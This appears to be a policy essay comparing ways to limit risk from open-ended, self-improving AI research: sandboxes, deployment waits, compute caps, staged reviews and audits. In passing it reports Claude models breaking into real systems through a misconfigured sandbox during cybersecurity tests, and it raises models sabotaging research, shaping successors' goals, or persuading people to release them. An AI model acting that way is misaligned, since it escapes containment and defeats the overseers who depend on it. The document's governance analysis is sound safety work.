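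Sandboxes do little to limit discovery in mathematics or programming, where a computer can score attempts inside the sandbox, but they limit it much more in chemistry or robotics, where a simulation may be wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring this loss with two simulators. Researchers would run a search that trains agents in the cruder one, then test those agents in the more accurate one. They could start by changing the physical constants of POET's obstacle courses.

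Sandboxes also depend on people building them correctly. A misconfiguration left internet access open in the cybersecurity tests where Claude models broke into real computer systems. And someone eventually has to take useful results out of the sandbox, so sandboxing only postpones the review of outputs.

### Speed, novelty and safety

All these limits trade something for safety, which recalls Sheth and colleagues' "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety. In the caption to their diagram, they claim that designers can't maximise all three at once, but in the text they make the stronger claim that improving any two must worsen the third.

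They prove neither. Their mathematics covers unpredictable outputs and safety certificates that lapse as a system changes, but not speed. As an illustration, they mention ClawHub, a registry where users of the OpenClaw assistant share skills. It grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities, roughly one for every ten skills. Without a slower-growing registry for comparison, this doesn't show that rapid growth caused them.

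The robot software example shows when the stronger claim holds. If the system produces n versions a week and the reviewers have H hours, the share they can check, up to a maximum of 1, is

share reviewed = H / (n × (4 + d²/4))

Once the reviewers have no spare time, raising both n and d must lower the share reviewed. But reviewing three versions a week with two changes each takes only 15 hours. The laboratory could move to five versions with four changes each, which would take all 40 available hours, and still review everything. Hiring reviewers would raise the share without reducing speed or novelty. Choosing outputs better could also help, since a system that produces fewer pointless variations gives its reviewers less to read.

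The triangle therefore applies only to a system whose reviewers are already working at full capacity. Sheth and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the triangle. They would allow freer exploration in art and games, and slower, more conservative exploration in drug discovery.

### Waiting before a new model goes to work

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss much of the danger. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them.

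Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Amodei wants legislation to impose such a limit, to prevent recursive self-improvement that people neither direct nor understand.

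Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates make the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

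annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how to enforce a wait. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, each time it saved a version for testing. Staff could then use that version only for safety tests until the wait was over. The wait would begin at 10 days and could rise to 90, and the auditor could release a named version early to deal with an emergency. The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, which stops a developer from slipping past it in small steps.

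Some open-ended systems would escape this kind of rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces no new weights, so it would not trigger the wait. annawang's proposal also lets a developer keep training a model during the wait, so a model that learns from puzzles it sets itself, as in *Absolute Zero*, could keep changing. If the rule instead counted every self-modified agent as a new model, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 steps would take about three years at 14 days each.

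AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stronger rule that would let companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. This would slow companies most when AI was improving fastest. For example, researchers would work with models nine points behind the best if capability rose by one point a month, and 45 points behind if it rose by five. The rule would also delay when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or to shape the next model's goals for its own purposes.

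The main alternative to a delay is a limit on computing power. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that capping the share of computing power used for capability research would be about as good as a lag, or slightly better, and they would ideally use both. Tadepalli also favours limits on research computing, having found that AI itself explains less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. A lag would leave the rest of that acceleration largely unaffected.

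### Reviews and audits

A review makes a company's next step depend on evidence as well as time. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes a full safety case, the kind of complete argument from evidence that other safety-critical industries use, as something to build towards.

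Outside auditors are starting to check such work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will work inside the company under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This arrangement is voluntary, but Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He also wants it to require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to let the government block either step.

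These rules suit models that pass through distinct stages. An open-ended system may never finish training, so there is no obvious time for the review. A novelty budget could provide one by requiring a new review whenever the system differs by a set amount from the last version that passed.

### How the limits compare with a delay

| Measure | Risk it removes | Ease of observing violations | Safety knowledge it keeps |
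|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty budget | Much of it, if the reviews are good | Hard without the run's logs | Nearly all |
| Search near safe behaviour | Mostly familiar dangers | Hard without the run's logs | Most, but little about unusual failures |
| Human or model choice of outputs | Depends on the judge | Hard without the run's logs | Nearly all |
| Sandbox | Most direct harm, until results leave | Inspectors can check the connections | Nearly all, apart from lessons of real use |
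| 14-day wait | Little | Fairly easy for large models | All |
| Nine-month lag | More, especially if progress is fast | Auditors must classify research | Most, if safety work is exempt |
| Staged review and audits | Depends on the tests | Easy to see that one happened, hard to judge its quality | All |
| Delay of open-ended research | All from those who comply, while it lasts | Inspectors must read code | Little about open-ended systems |

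A 14-day wait and a delay to one line of research both seem to gain little time. Lifland's figure for the wait is four weeks, slightly more than the rough estimate of three weeks for a year without open-endedness research, because the wait affects all research that uses new models. If there were a sudden jump of the kind Clune described, the delay would gain more time than the wait. Either way, as Gan found, most of the benefit depends on what safety researchers do with the time.

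Companies could evade many of these rules by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research, including a delay, fails if companies can do this. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job, with its user, model and computing time, for auditors to check. They consider their basic method too easy to cheat and estimate that stronger auditing could bring the error down to about 6%.

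That is good enough for large models but useless against small experiments. Six per cent of the computation in a training run of 10^26 operations would be enough for about 20 million of the five-minute NanoChat runs. A delay on open-endedness research has to catch experiments that small, whereas a wait or a lag applies mainly to the strongest models, which few companies can train.

The limits clearly preserve more knowledge than a delay would, and some would add to it, such as a wait that reserves time for safety tests. The nine-month lag is the exception, because safety researchers also benefit from the newest models. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but admits that companies might disguise other work as safety. Requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research would remove most of the reward for cheating.

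### Limits on a system built to surprise

A sceptic could reply that these limits are most likely to fail on the outputs that matter most. Ecoffet and colleagues consider a similar doubt, that small changes spread unpredictably through an open-ended search, so its designers may be unable to tell in advance which constraints will keep its products safe. But Ecoffet and colleagues think the search may also contain regularities that people could learn to exploit, and they leave the question open.

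Suppose a system produces 100 dangerous outputs. Ninety resemble hazards that reviewers know, and each would do one unit of harm. The other ten are unlike anything seen before, and each would do 50 units. If reviewers stop all the familiar outputs and none of the unfamiliar ones, they catch 90% of the dangerous outputs but prevent only about 15% of the harm. If all the outputs were equally harmful, the reviewers would prevent 90% of the harm.

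Sheth and colleagues answer sceptics by arguing that studying the risks early makes heavy-handed regulation less likely. That is a reason to pursue their research, but it doesn't settle whether the limits would hold.

The objection applies mainly to limits that depend on recognising danger. A safe region, a model of acceptable tasks and a human reviewer can all fail on something unfamiliar. A sandbox, a cap on computing power and a fixed wait apply equally to every output, so an unfamiliar one is no more likely to get past them unless it exploits a flaw in the sandbox or persuades someone to release it.

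A delay has the same advantage while it lasts. Once it ended, developers would have to run the same kind of system under the same kind of containment. If they had spent the delay testing small, contained systems, they would know more about where containment fails. If the delay had been a total ban, they would be trying containment for the first time on whatever they built next.
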